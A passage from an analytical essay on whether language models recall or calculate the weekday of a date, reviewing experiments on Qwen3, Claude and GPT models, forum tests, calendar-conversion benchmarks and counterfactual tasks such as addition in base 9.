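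The traces of the four Qwen3 models help explain the difference. For weekdays, 63 to 77% of the date–weekday pairs the models wrote were correct, and 93 to 99% of the traces named a weekday formula, either Zeller's congruence (a nineteenth-century rule that adds up terms for the parts of a date), the Kim Larsen formula, or Doomsday. For sexagenary days, 71 to 82% of the traces contained no pair of date and sexagenary day, and at most 1% contained a correct one, so the models had almost nothing to count from. Even with a higher token limit, Qwen3-32B wrote only 288 tokens in a typical answer, which Han and Liu consider too few for the count.

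It is harder to tell how the models reached their weekdays. Han and Liu graded the sexagenary traces step by step, but for the weekday traces they report only the stated pairs of dates and weekdays and the names of formulas. Naming a formula doesn't prove that the model used it. A stated pair, such as 1 January 1941 and Wednesday, is itself a quick answer to a weekday question, and it could have come from memory or from a calculation whose steps don't appear in the trace.

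When given an anchor, the four Qwen3 models used it in nearly all their traces, but they mostly went wrong in counting the days. Only 26 to 51% of the traces contained the correct number. Qwen3-8B had the right count in 51% of its traces but the right answer for only 17% of the dates, so in at least a third of cases it failed at a later step, such as taking the remainder or matching it to a name.

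The weekday anchor lowered the accuracy of all seven reasoning models, from a drop of one point for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to 34 points for Qwen3-32B, which fell from 83% to 49%. Some of Qwen3-32B's drop came from 13 answers that reached the length limit. The reference table also contained a lot of irrelevant material about stems and branches, which may have contributed. The anchor may also have led the models to attempt a long day count, which they do badly, when they would otherwise have used a formula or remembered a nearby date.

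Qwen3.6 shows most clearly why a low sexagenary score is weak evidence that a model can't count and must therefore recall weekdays. Unaided, it got 93% of weekdays right but only 2% of sexagenary days, and only 6% of sexagenary days with a limit of about 24,000 tokens. It could count quite well but lacked a correctly remembered anchor. Most of the anchors it wrote down were false, often because it mistook the sign of a year for the sign of a day. With the longer limit, 39% of its wrong answers were exactly what a correct count from one of these false anchors would give, against 6% expected by chance. When it had a true anchor and enough tokens, it got 69% of sexagenary days right.

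The two Qwen3.8 models could recall a date's sexagenary day and count days. They stated a correct date and sexagenary day in 99 to 100% of their traces, and a correct day count in 94 to 97%. With the longer limit, they got 92% and 87% of the sexagenary days right. Scores at the shorter limit are rough, since repeat runs of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranged from 61 to 88%. A typical answer took nearly 6,000 tokens.

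When the same two models answered immediately, without written working, they correctly named 57% and 84% of the weekdays but 4% of the sexagenary days. They had learned an anchor date and knew how to count from it, but they could not do so without writing. Their immediate weekday answers are therefore unlikely to have come from counting thousands of days.

Three proprietary models also did well on the sexagenary days. With tools switched off and reasoning effort set to low, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 71% right, Claude Sonnet 5.5 96% and Claude Opus 5.5 98%. At high effort, Haiku reached 95%. The models' typical low-effort answers were 308 to 1,010 tokens long, shorter than those of the Qwen3.8 models but long enough to include reasoning. The results show that these models can work out a place in a calendar cycle. They don't show how the models would name a weekday, because Han and Liu did not run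 the weekday control on them.

### From short answers and near misses to recall

Han and Liu base their case for recall on the short direct answers and the near misses, considered alongside the failures on the sixty-day cycle. They contrast recall with "a count", which leaves out another form of computation, adding up codes without finding the number of days between two dates.

The answers were only 7 to 12 tokens long, which rules out written working, but the model could still have calculated internally. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 internally and converting 14 into February. The code method also consists mostly of adding a few small numbers. Counting days into the tens of thousands requires much more calculation, so the short answers are stronger evidence against day counting than against the code method.

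The near misses are even more ambiguous. Two of the six wrong weekdays are next to the right one, so if a model's errors were random, 33% of them would be off by one day. The two smallest models matched that rate, but for the other nine it was 62 to 96%. Gemma gave 27 wrong weekdays, and 26 of them were off by one day.

The simplest form of recall does not predict this. If a model stored a separate entry for each date and guessed blindly when an entry was missing, only a third of its wrong answers would also be off by one day. Recall would produce more near misses only if the model confused similar dates. That is plausible, because a model that mixed up 4 October 1941 with the same date in 1940 or 1942, or with the day before or after, would be wrong by exactly one day.

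Calculation produces near misses at least as readily. Forgetting the leap day among the leftover years in the Doomsday sum for 1941 gives a Friday, and counting forward from New Year's Day 1900 as if that year had a 29 February gives a Sunday.

Language models make slips of this kind. *Test of Time* (2024), a test of reasoning about time, found that the most common error on questions about durations was being off by exactly one day. These errors made up about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Both models, which are now old, also often mishandled leap years when counting days across several years. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, likewise found that being off by one was the most common error among six open models on questions about time with numerical answers. Their result bears less directly on weekdays, since many of those errors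 were in years, and some came from questions with two defensible answers, such as someone's age when only the year of birth is given.

The best evidence comes from Han and Liu's traces. When Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had an anchor but wrote a wrong day count, half of the counts closest to the true count were within two days of it, and the median error was one day. These written calculations missed by the same margin as the quick weekday answers.

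Reasoning also did not reduce the share of errors that were near misses. Among the four Qwen3 models and Qwen3.6, near misses made up 75 to 88% of the wrong weekdays with reasoning and 63 to 82% without it. If near misses are just as common in answers that follow pages of arithmetic, they are weak evidence of recall, although the reasoning models may have been recalling weekdays too.

The direction of the errors might help more. A model that counts forward from an earlier reference date and misses a leap day always gives an answer one day early, whereas a model that confuses neighbouring dates should make errors in both directions. Han and Liu report only the size of the errors.

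The sixty-day cycle is harder mainly because its shortcuts are less well known than the week's. The scores on stems and branches suggest that the cycle's length is not the main problem, and the tests with a supplied anchor show that a missing anchor is not the whole problem for direct answers. Each year moves a date five or six places in the sixty-day cycle, compared with one or two weekdays. Month and century codes like those for weekdays also exist, but few people have ever needed them. There are also more patterns to learn, because the sixty-day cycle needs 120 year calendars instead of 14, and they repeat every 80 years instead of every 28.

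A model that had learned the weekday codes and added them internally, with an occasional leap-year error, would answer in a dozen tokens, get most weekdays right, be off by one day when it was wrong, and be unable to give the sexagenary day. Han and Liu obtained these results, but a model that had memorized many date–weekday pairs would produce them too.

The design of the control adds some further doubt. Han and Liu wrote their main hypotheses before querying any model, but they thought of the weekday questions only after seeing the first results. They used one wording, in Chinese, and asked each question once in each setting. The gap itself is still credible, because it is too large to depend much on the choice of wording. The explanation for it is more doubtful, because they made no predictions beforehand about near misses or short answers that the data could have contradicted.

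The range of dates also gives some reason to doubt that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next relied only on memorized pairs of dates and weekdays. Han and Liu mention counts of up to about 55,000 days, and a count of that length from October 1949 ends in 2100. Few texts give the weekday of a date that far ahead. If the 100 dates were spread evenly from 1900 to 2100, more than a third would fall after 2026. A model that had memorized every past weekday and guessed the rest would then score about 68%, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 84%. This comparison depends on the assumed spread of dates, and online calendars do list future weekdays.

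The best-supported conclusion is that models answering directly do not find weekdays by a general day count that they could equally apply to another cycle. The clearest evidence comes from the two Qwen3.8 models, which could count days in writing but failed on sexagenary days when they answered directly. The larger models use some method specific to the week. They may store complete pairs of dates and weekdays, store a smaller set of anchor dates and make a short count from the nearest one, or use a set of codes. Stored pairs are plausible because weekdays are common in ordinary text, but the experiment does not favour that explanation over the other two.

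### A fairer control

An unfamiliar seven-day cycle would remove the difference in length. A researcher could tell a model that days carry the letters A to G in a repeating order and that 1 October 1949 was an A, and then ask for the letter of 4 October 1941. Since the dates are exactly 417 weeks apart, the answer is A. The model would have no stored pairs of dates and letters, and the question would supply the only reference date it needs.

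Unfortunately, the model could still use the ordinary week. Each letter in an invented seven-day cycle always falls on the same weekday, so a model that remembered both dates as Saturdays would know without counting that they shared a letter.

An eight-day cycle blocks this shortcut. With the letters A to H and the same anchor, 2,919 days are 364 full cycles plus 7 days. Seven places back from A is B, and knowing about weekdays would not help a model find it. A random guess is right one time in eight, which is close enough to one in seven for a fair comparison. A model that counts days should do about equally well on both invented cycles. A model that gets weekdays some other way and translates them into letters should do well with seven letters but fall to about chance with eight.

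Before running such a test, the researcher should write down the predictions. The test should use several wordings in more than one language, and include some anchors only a few days from the target date to check that the model has understood the invented cycle. Asking the ordinary weekday questions as well, with and without reasoning, would fill the gap that Han and Liu left for the Claude models.

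Even this control could not show whether a model stores date-weekday pairs or uses a set of codes. Either would give the model the weekday, which would help with seven letters but not with eight. Distinguishing the two requires dates whose weekdays hardly anyone has written down.

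## Accuracy and errors across years

Few people have had reason to write down the weekday of 28 December 1905, and fewer still that of 11 August 2048. The same calendar rules apply to every date, so if a model is less accurate for some years than for others, the cause must lie in the model. Recall and calculation should produce different patterns of errors.

### Four patterns of failure

| Route | Where accuracy should fall | What the errors should look like |
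|---|---|---|
| A separate entry for each date | On dates that texts seldom pair with a weekday, including most dates well after the training cutoff | Scattered, with right and wrong answers side by side in the same month |
| An anchor for each year and a count from it | In whole years with a missing or false anchor, or in the part of a leap year after 29 February | Off by the same number of days, in the same direction, for months on end |
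| Codes for the parts of a date | In no particular period | Occasional slips, such as a forgotten leap-year correction in January or February |
| A full day count | Gradually, with distance from the starting date | More missed leap days and more slips with large numbers |

1 January 1911 was a Sunday. A model that recalled it as a Monday and counted correctly from there would give a weekday one day late for every date in 1911. A model that started from the right weekday in 1944 but left out that year's leap day would be right in January and February and one day early from March to December.

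An average for each year would hide much of this. A model that calculates from an anchor for each year should get almost all of a year's dates right or almost all of them wrong, whereas one that recalls each date separately could get 60% right, including the famous dates. The most informative plot would show every date separately, with the size and direction of its error.

### Sixty dates on a developer forum

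The closest thing to such a plot is an informal test of two older models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. In *4o/4o Mini know the dates*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that was online by December 2024, a user remarked that both models were surprisingly good at naming the weekday of a date. Another user checked this with a short program that picks random dates, asks a model for the weekday of each and compares the answers with Python's built-in calendar.

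The posted code allows only the seven weekday names as answers and cuts the output off at 10 tokens, so the model has no room to write out a calculation. The prompt also describes the model as a "megasavant" with "instant recall", but this wording is not evidence that the model recalls anything. The user posted one list of 30 dates for GPT-4o and two for GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Years covered | Past dates right | Future dates right |
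|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1954–2040 | 27 of 27 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o mini, first list | 1945–2040 | 21 of 21 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, second list | 1901–2050 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o mini, both lists | 1901–2050 | 48 of 48 | 5 of 12 |

If GPT-4o mini had been equally likely to fail on any of its 60 dates, the chance of all seven errors falling among the 12 future dates would be about one in 490,000. The drop is therefore real, but its size is uncertain, because 5 right answers out of 12 are compatible with an accuracy on future dates of anywhere from 15 to 72%. The test also can't show where the drop begins, because the latest past date is in October 2022 and the earliest future date is in March 2029. GPT-4o may have been better at future dates, but three of them are too few to tell.

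These are GPT-4o mini's answers for the future dates.

| Date | Correct weekday | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2029 | Tuesday | Tuesday | none |
| 18 October 2030 | Friday | Friday | none |
| 26 November 2031 | Wednesday | Thursday | a day late |
| 15 February 2036 | Friday | Saturday | a day late |
| 13 April 2036 | Sunday | Monday | a day late |
| 2 June 2036 | Monday | Monday | none |
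| 3 August 2038 | Tuesday | Tuesday | none |
| 3 March 2039 | Thursday | Thursday | none |
| 20 April 2040 | Friday | Saturday | a day late |
| 7 December 2041 | Saturday | Sunday | a day late |
| 11 August 2048 | Tuesday | Monday | a day early |
| 27 April 2050 | Wednesday | Thursday | a day late |

The user wondered whether the model had a "year 2038 bug", like the computer clocks that run out in January of that year. It did not, because three of the errors are for dates before 2038 and two of the right answers are for dates after the clocks run out. All seven errors are near misses, which both recall and calculation can produce. Six of the seven are a day late, but a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight if late and early errors were equally likely.

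The past dates are more revealing because the program chose them at random, so most are days on which nothing famous happened, such as 17 April 1901, 8 May 1904 and 28 December 1905. GPT-4o mini got all 48 right, including the 13 before 1950. If it stored a separate entry for each date, it should have had gaps in these early decades, for which there is less text. A perfect score on 48 random dates implies, with reasonable confidence, an accuracy of at least 94%. To reach that accuracy from separate entries, the model would have had to learn the weekdays of nearly all the 44,560 dates from 1901 to 2022 one by one.

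This makes it unlikely that models simply recall the weekday for each date separately, but it does not rule that out. A network could easily store a table of that size, and digitized newspapers and online calendars give weekdays for obscure dates.

A general formula does not explain the results any better. In the method that adds codes for the parts of a date, the sums for 1936 and 2036 differ only in the century number and should be equally easy. GPT-4o mini got all eight of its dates between 1931 and 1950 right, but only three of its ten dates between 2031 and 2050. It did not use the 28-year cycle either. Each future year on the list has the same calendar as a year between 2001 and 2022; for example, 26 November is a Wednesday in both 2003 and 2031. The model made no errors on dates between 2001 and 2022.

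Storing one anchor per year, the weekday on which the year began, would explain the results for past dates well. A model that calculated other dates from these anchors would need only 122 of them for 1901 to 2022 and would do as well on obscure dates as on famous ones. It would be less reliable for future years, because fewer texts describe them. The three dates in 2036 are harder to explain this way. A wrong anchor would have made all three answers wrong, but the answers for February and April were a day late and the answer for June was right. Omitting the leap-year correction in the code method would give Saturday for 15 February 2036, which was the model's answer, but that correction doesn't apply to April. The model may have stored the anchor for 2036 only weakly, so that its answers varied between two neighbouring weekdays.

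A network that learns from examples may pick up a procedure that works throughout the years its examples cover, even for dates it has never seen with a weekday, but fails outside them. Within those years, the network would be computing the weekday. The test cannot distinguish such a procedure from a table of years. A fall in accuracy after the training cutoff is therefore good evidence against a fully general method, but weaker evidence that the model remembers each weekday it gets right.

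### Past, present and future

Larger studies have also found that models do worse on future dates, though on questions that weren't about weekdays. *SPAN* (2025) tested conversions between calendars at five-year steps from July 1960 to July 2060, and accuracy dropped sharply for future dates. The models typically wrote 150 to 300 tokens per answer, so the drop also occurs when models don't answer directly.

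Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, compared ten models' accuracy on dates from four periods. They took 500 questions, such as which team a footballer played for on a given date, each with a passage, and wrote each date in six formats. All ten models did best on dates from 2010 to 2025 and worst on dates after 2025. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
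|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.9% | 70.5% | 58.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49.5% | 62.4% | 73.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.0% | 64.8% | 67.2% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3% | 48.8% | 50.5% | 42.8% |

The exact percentages may be unreliable, because elsewhere in the paper GPT-4o mini's overall score on the same task is 53.2%, which is lower than its score in any of the four periods. The questions also depend on knowledge of people and events, so a model could do worse on older dates simply because it knows less about the 1960s.

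Bhatia and colleagues propose a different cause, which would also affect weekday questions. Before a model processes a date, a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens, which often don't line up with the year, month and day. It may split 20250312 into 202, 503 and 12, which puts the last digit of the year in the same token as the month. They score this fragmentation from 0, when the tokens match the year, month and day, up to 1. Across six models and four periods, more fragmentation went with lower accuracy (r = −0.61). If tokenizers fragment unusual years more than recent ones, a model could fail on those years even if it used a formula that works for any year.

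Tokenization clearly affects accuracy. The OLMo model scored 65% when the dates had slashes, as in 2025/03/12, and 50% when the same digits ran together. But tokenization cannot explain the whole pattern over time. For the Qwen models, fragmentation is 0.58 both before 2000 and after 2025, yet all four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored two to three points lower on the later dates. Bhatia and colleagues note that the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy is not particularly strong, partly because some tokenizers fragment dates from every period equally and the models differ so much in size.

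Tokenization also poorly explains the forum test results. According to the same paper, the tokenizers of OpenAI's models typically split long numbers into three-digit pieces. That would divide 1936 into 193 and 6, and 2036 into 203 and 6, so both years should be equally easy to read. The program also wrote the month as a word, which keeps it separate from the digits of the year.

Nobody appears to have published weekday accuracy by the year of the date for the models of 2026. Han and Liu give each model a single weekday score for all 100 dates. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) has about 10,500 questions on clock changes, time zones and week numbers, but it generates most of them from the time-zone rules for 2024 to 2026, a range too narrow to show any trend. Measuring accuracy by year would take little compute. A direct answer takes about ten tokens, so a model could name the weekday of all 73,414 dates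 from 1900 to 2100 in fewer than a million tokens of output.

### Holidays and ordinary days

Comparing famous and less famous dates within a single year is another way to vary how often a date appeared with its weekday in a model's training text. In *Lost in Time*, Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) showed seven models pictures of full-year calendars for ten years and asked six questions about each calendar. These included the weekdays of Christmas and New Year's Day, of less celebrated dates such as 15 March and 21 November, and of the 100th and 153rd days of the year. The models had to answer without explanation.

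OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, got 80% of these questions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47%, GPT-4o 43% and Gemini 2.0 32%. The three open-weight models scored between 12 and 20%, close to the 14% expected from guessing. Proprietary models such as o1 and Claude did much better on the popular holidays than on the other questions. Saxena and colleagues suggest this may reflect memorized patterns in the training data.

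That is plausible, since people often mention the weekday Christmas falls on. But a model can read the answer to every question off the picture, and *When 1+1 ≠ 2* classes the study as a test of perception rather than of calendar reasoning in text. New Year's Day is also easy to find on a calendar because it comes first. The 100th day is hard to find by any method because the model must first work out that it is 10 April (9 April in a leap year). The fairest comparison is between Christmas and 21 November, since both require looking up one date in the same picture. However, there were only ten calendars, so each model answered only ten questions of each type.

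Saxena and colleagues also plot accuracy by year. Each year has only six questions, so one answer changes that year's accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and the plot cannot show whether the models did better on some years than on others.

A version without pictures would test recall better. It could ask for the weekday of Christmas and of 21 November in each year from 1900 to 2100. Both dates fall after the leap day and are always 34 days apart, one day short of five weeks. A model that uses an anchor for the year or a general formula should therefore do about equally well on both. Consistently better results for Christmas would suggest that the model recalls the weekdays of individual dates.

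### Last year's calendar

Some of the wrong weekdays that models give would be right for a different year. 1 September was a Monday in 2025 and a Tuesday in 2026. If someone asks a chatbot on 1 September 2026 for the date of next Monday, the correct answer is 7 September, but a model that uses the 2025 calendar will answer 8 September, a day late. If the person instead asks what weekday 1 September 2026 is, the same mistake makes the model answer Monday, a day early.

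A model that relies on recall could easily give a 2026 date its 2025 weekday. Notices and emails often leave out the year, as in "Monday, September 1". If most of a model's training text is from 2025 or earlier, it will contain far more of these dates for 2025 than for 2026.

*Bug* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, describes errors of this type in gpt-realtime, a model for spoken conversation that a developer was using to take reservations. On Saturday 14 February 2026, a caller asked for Tuesday, and the model booked 18 February, a Wednesday. The model's instructions gave the current date, including the year and weekday, and even used this case as an example, with 17 February as the coming Tuesday. Another time, the model gave "Friday 14th" when Friday was the 13th. According to the developer, the dates always matched the 2025 calendar.

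The model's wrong dates for 2026 match the 2025 calendar, which could mean that it used the old calendar or that it tended to be a day late. Every date in 2026 falls exactly one weekday later than in 2025, so both explanations predict the same errors, and more examples from 2026 cannot separate them. The post gives only two specific errors and no count of how often the model was right, though its title says that the model "usually" makes the mistake.

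The developer also asked gpt-realtime for the date of next Tuesday with only "You are a helpful assistant" as its instructions, and again got a wrong date. This test adds little evidence, because the model no longer had the current date. The errors stopped once the developer put a printed calendar into the instructions. That fix would work against either cause, because the model could read the date from the calendar instead of recalling or calculating it.

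A model that has just read that the year is 2026 might still go by 2025. Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar with verb tenses. When they told models that it was some other year, the models gave that year as the current one 94.6% of the time, but the tense the models chose after phrases such as "In 2030 there" shifted to match the new year only 1.7% of the time. An instruction can therefore change the year a model states while leaving patterns from its training text in place. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test weekdays, so their result makes it more plausible, but does not show, that a model would use 2025's weekdays for 2026 dates.

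Other reports give mixed evidence that models use the wrong year's calendar. In *Claude Wrote the Wrong Weekday on All 5 Dates*, DavidAI311 describes an email in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, offered five interview slots and got every weekday wrong. The only error the post specifies is Monday for 2 June 2026, which was a Tuesday. That is one day early and matches the 2025 calendar. DavidAI311 attributes the errors to random guessing among the seven weekdays, which would get all five wrong 46% of the time, but Han and Liu's larger models did far better than guessing. In *Why does GPT-4.1 get weekdays wrong in long date tasks?*, another developer reports weekdays that were one or more days ahead or behind, even though the instructions gave the current date. Consistently substituting one year's calendar for the next year's would not produce errors in both directions.

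Sometimes the error comes from outside the model. *Incorrect year in agent system context (user_info)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a user of the programming tool Cursor found the software giving its model the date "Sunday Jun 14, 2025". June 14 is a Sunday in 2026, so only the year was wrong. A model that then used the 2025 calendar would have been using the year it was given, and could have calculated every weekday correctly for that year.

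None of GPT-4o mini's seven errors in the forum test matches the previous year's calendar. That calendar gives weekdays that are too early, and six of the answers were too late. The seventh, Monday for 11 August 2048, was one day early, but the 2047 calendar would have given Sunday, two days early, because 2048 has a leap day in February.

Leap years make it possible to test whether a model is using the previous year's calendar or is habitually one day late. From 1 March 2028 to 28 February 2029, the previous year's calendar will be two weekdays out, while a habit of being one day late will still produce one-day errors. Researchers can run the same test now by telling a model that today is a date in the autumn of 2024 and asking for the date of next Tuesday. In 2027, a model that always uses the 2025 calendar would be two weekdays out, while one that uses the previous year's calendar would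 be one weekday out.

### People who know the weekday

Some people, many of them autistic savants, can name the weekday of almost any date within seconds. Psychologists have long asked whether they remember the weekdays or calculate them. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* attributes the skill to long preoccupation with calendars, from which people extract regularities such as the 28-year and 400-year cycles. According to *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language*, they can do this after seeing only a few calendars and without using an explicit algorithm.

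Future dates are a useful test because nobody can remember living through them. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* reports that an autistic man called FC, tested in 2011, got nine out of ten right both for dates from 1993 to 2011 and for dates from 2013 to 2031. Psychologists also ask the reverse question, such as which months of 2007 had a Monday the fifth. Ordinary people can learn to calculate weekdays too. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* reports about 75% accuracy after 35 minutes of training.

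Response times can reveal memorized material. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* describes how Ronald Doerfler timed the mental calculator Daniel Tammet as he recited the digits of 13 divided by 97. Tammet slowed down where one memorized block of digits would end and the next begin.

Remote years, reversed questions and patterns of errors can also be used to test language models. Response times are mostly not useful, because a network does about the same amount of computation for each token whether the date is in 1948 or 2048. The length of a reasoning trace is a rough substitute, but direct answers have no trace.

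## Unfamiliar calendars and altered rules

Researchers can test a model on dates far in the future, for which it has few stored weekdays. They can also make the stored weekdays wrong by changing a fact or rule of the calendar and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. A model that calculates its answers can use the new information, so it should stay accurate, while a model that recalls them will keep giving the old weekdays.

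### If 1 January 2000 had been a Monday

1 January 2000 was a Saturday. Suppose a user tells a model that it was a Monday, keeps every other rule of the calendar, and asks for the weekday of 4 October 1941. The two dates are 21,273 days apart, or exactly 3,039 weeks, so they share a weekday and the right answer is Monday. A model that recalls the real weekday will answer Saturday.

However, because the dates share a weekday, a model could also answer correctly by repeating the "Monday" in the question. Testing a date that falls on a different weekday can reveal this. 7 December 1941 was actually a Sunday, the day after a Saturday, so in the altered calendar it is a Tuesday, and a model that repeats "Monday" would get it wrong.

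| What the model does | 4 October 1941 | 7 December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from the stated date | Monday | Tuesday |
| Recalls the real weekday | Saturday | Sunday |
| Repeats the weekday in the question | Monday | Monday |
| Recalls the real weekday and adds two days | Monday | Tuesday |
| Adds codes, with the real century number | Saturday | Sunday |

The last two rows limit what the test can show. Changing one anchor moves every weekday by the same two days, so a model can get the right answer by recalling "Saturday" and adding two, without counting days from the anchor. A model that adds codes for the parts of a date will also answer Saturday unless it raises the code for the 1900s from 1 to 3. With that change, 41 + 10 + 3 + 6 + 4 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 1, or Monday. An answer of Saturday therefore means that the model relied on something about the real calendar, but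 not necessarily on a stored weekday for that date.

No published study seems to have asked models this question, so the evidence comes from other tasks altered in the same way.

### Adding in base 9

The method goes back to Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), who called such tests "counterfactual tasks" in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They treat a task as a function of an input and a "world", the conditions people normally take for granted. For addition, the usual world includes base 10. In base 9, the procedure of adding columns and carrying stays the same, but the answers change. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 and 63 in base 9. The other ten tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and Python programs in which lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0.

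GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse under the altered rules. These are GPT-4's scores for adding two-digit numbers step by step, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| One example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
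| Sixteen examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues call this a memorization-like effect. But a single example raised accuracy in base 8 from 60% to 97%, so the model could already add in base 8 but often failed to when only given the instruction.

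The results for longer numbers are the most relevant to weekdays. There are only 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, few enough to memorize, but 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers. GPT-4 still got 83.4% of the four-digit sums right in base 10, and it cannot have seen most of them in training, so it must have been calculating. In base 11 it got only 8.9% right. A model can thus calculate under the usual rules and still fail badly when the rules change, because its procedure is tied to them. Weekday codes with a fixed century number would be one such procedure. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together.

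### Reasoning models on altered tasks

GPT-4 was not a reasoning model in the current sense, and some newer models do far better. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. For example, if the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z, the letter after "m q a" is t. Some puzzles used neighbouring letters and others used every second letter.

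| Model | Neighbouring letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues did not run the puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much scrambling lowered the weaker models' scores. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which scored 99%, so scrambling can't have lowered its score much. It did worse at its low effort setting, where it got 89.3% of the neighbouring-letter puzzles right. Qwen3.8-27B, which counted days well in writing in Han and Liu's test, solved only 3% of the every-second-letter puzzles that involved repairing a faulty sequence, compared with an average of about 75% on the other five kinds.

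Arithmetic in unusual bases still causes trouble for smaller models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each sum, with numbers of one to ten digits. Every base-10 addition had at least one right answer among the 32. In base-7 multiplication, 40% of the problems on average had none. That comparison changes the operation as well as the base, so it overstates the effect of the base. The repeated attempts are informative in another way. On three-digit additions in base 7, the smallest model got 8% right at the first try and 98% within 32 tries, so a first failure said little about what it could do. (The same method would be useless for weekdays, because random guessing would hit the right one of seven within 32 tries 99% of the time.)

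Whether the question states the new rule also matters. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on coding questions that stated the changed condition, but got less than half right when they first had to infer a hidden condition. The Monday question states its change, so it is one of the easier kind. It also has one right answer, unlike the open-ended "what if" questions in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and second but were still far from perfect.

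A capable reasoning model that has room to write out its steps would therefore probably get the Monday question right. This would show that the model can calculate, but it wouldn't show whether the model does so when someone wants an immediate answer about the weekday of a real date.

### Converting between real calendars

Calendars that appear less often in text provide a milder version of the test. Their rules are real, but a model's training text contains fewer of the answers.

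*SPAN* pairs the Gregorian calendar with the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka calendars. Some questions give today's date in one calendar and ask for the date in the other some days or weeks earlier or later. For instance, if today is 29 May 2024, the date three days later is the 25th day of the fourth Chinese month. Others ask about festivals up to five years away. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered 37,380 questions and got 34.5% right on average. Accuracy fell on future dates for both ordinary dates and festivals, and in both directions of conversion.

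*SPAN* pools the five calendars, although some are much easier to convert than others. The Shaka calendar has the same leap years as the Gregorian, so a short rule converts its dates. Chinese months begin at the new moon, so converting their dates requires either astronomical calculation or a table. Failure on a Shaka date would therefore be much stronger evidence that a model isn't calculating than failure on a Chinese date.

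Some of the comparisons do point towards stored associations. Four of the six models did better on festivals than on other dates, by 3 to 13 percentage points, and *SPAN* suggests that festival dates are more common in training text. All six also did better converting from the Gregorian calendar than into it, by 4 to 17 points. *SPAN* suggests that this too comes from training text, since writers usually start from the Gregorian date. A simpler explanation may be that a model that follows the order of the question adds the days before converting, and adding ten days is easier in the Gregorian calendar, with its more familiar month lengths.

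GPT-4o answered 43.7% of the questions correctly with web search, and o1 answered 59.3% correctly. GPT-4o's score rose to 95.3% when it instead wrote short programs that could call a conversion function. It must have interpreted nearly all the questions correctly to do this, so misreading cannot explain most of the failures. However, the function supplied both the facts and the arithmetic, so the result does not show which one the model had lacked.

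The Japanese calendar numbers years from the start of an era, so 1992 was Heisei 4. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* found that Japanese-trained models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 converted years almost perfectly. They could have done this from memory, since the eras tested cover only about 150 years. The same models did much worse when they had to add ten years across a change of era. Ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7, because the Heisei era ended in its 31st year, but several models gave answers such as "Heisei 37". This mistake is only weak evidence of calculation. The models seem to have added ten and missed the change of era, but they may instead have learned "Heisei 37" from Japanese documents written before the era changed in 2019, where it was common, for example as an expiry date.

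### The same rules in other words

Researchers can also keep the rules and change the wording. CivilTime-Bench, the benchmark in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, has 10,000 test questions generated by the same programs as its 60,011 training examples. Another 500 test questions, written by GPT-5 Pro and checked by three people, resemble everyday requests about meetings, bills and deadlines.

Fine-tuning (extra training) on the 60,011 examples raised four models' scores on the generated questions to between 74.6% and 86.6%. Three of the four models have valid scores on both sets.

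| Model | Generated, fine-tuned | Everyday wording, fine-tuned | Everyday wording, eight examples instead of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 39.6% | 42.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 45.2% | 35.8% |
| Phi-4 | 74.6% | 36.6% | 46.4% |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-5-nano correctly answered 73.2% of the everyday questions and 76.9% of a sample of 1,000 generated questions. So the everyday questions are not much harder in themselves, at least for a model that can handle both kinds.

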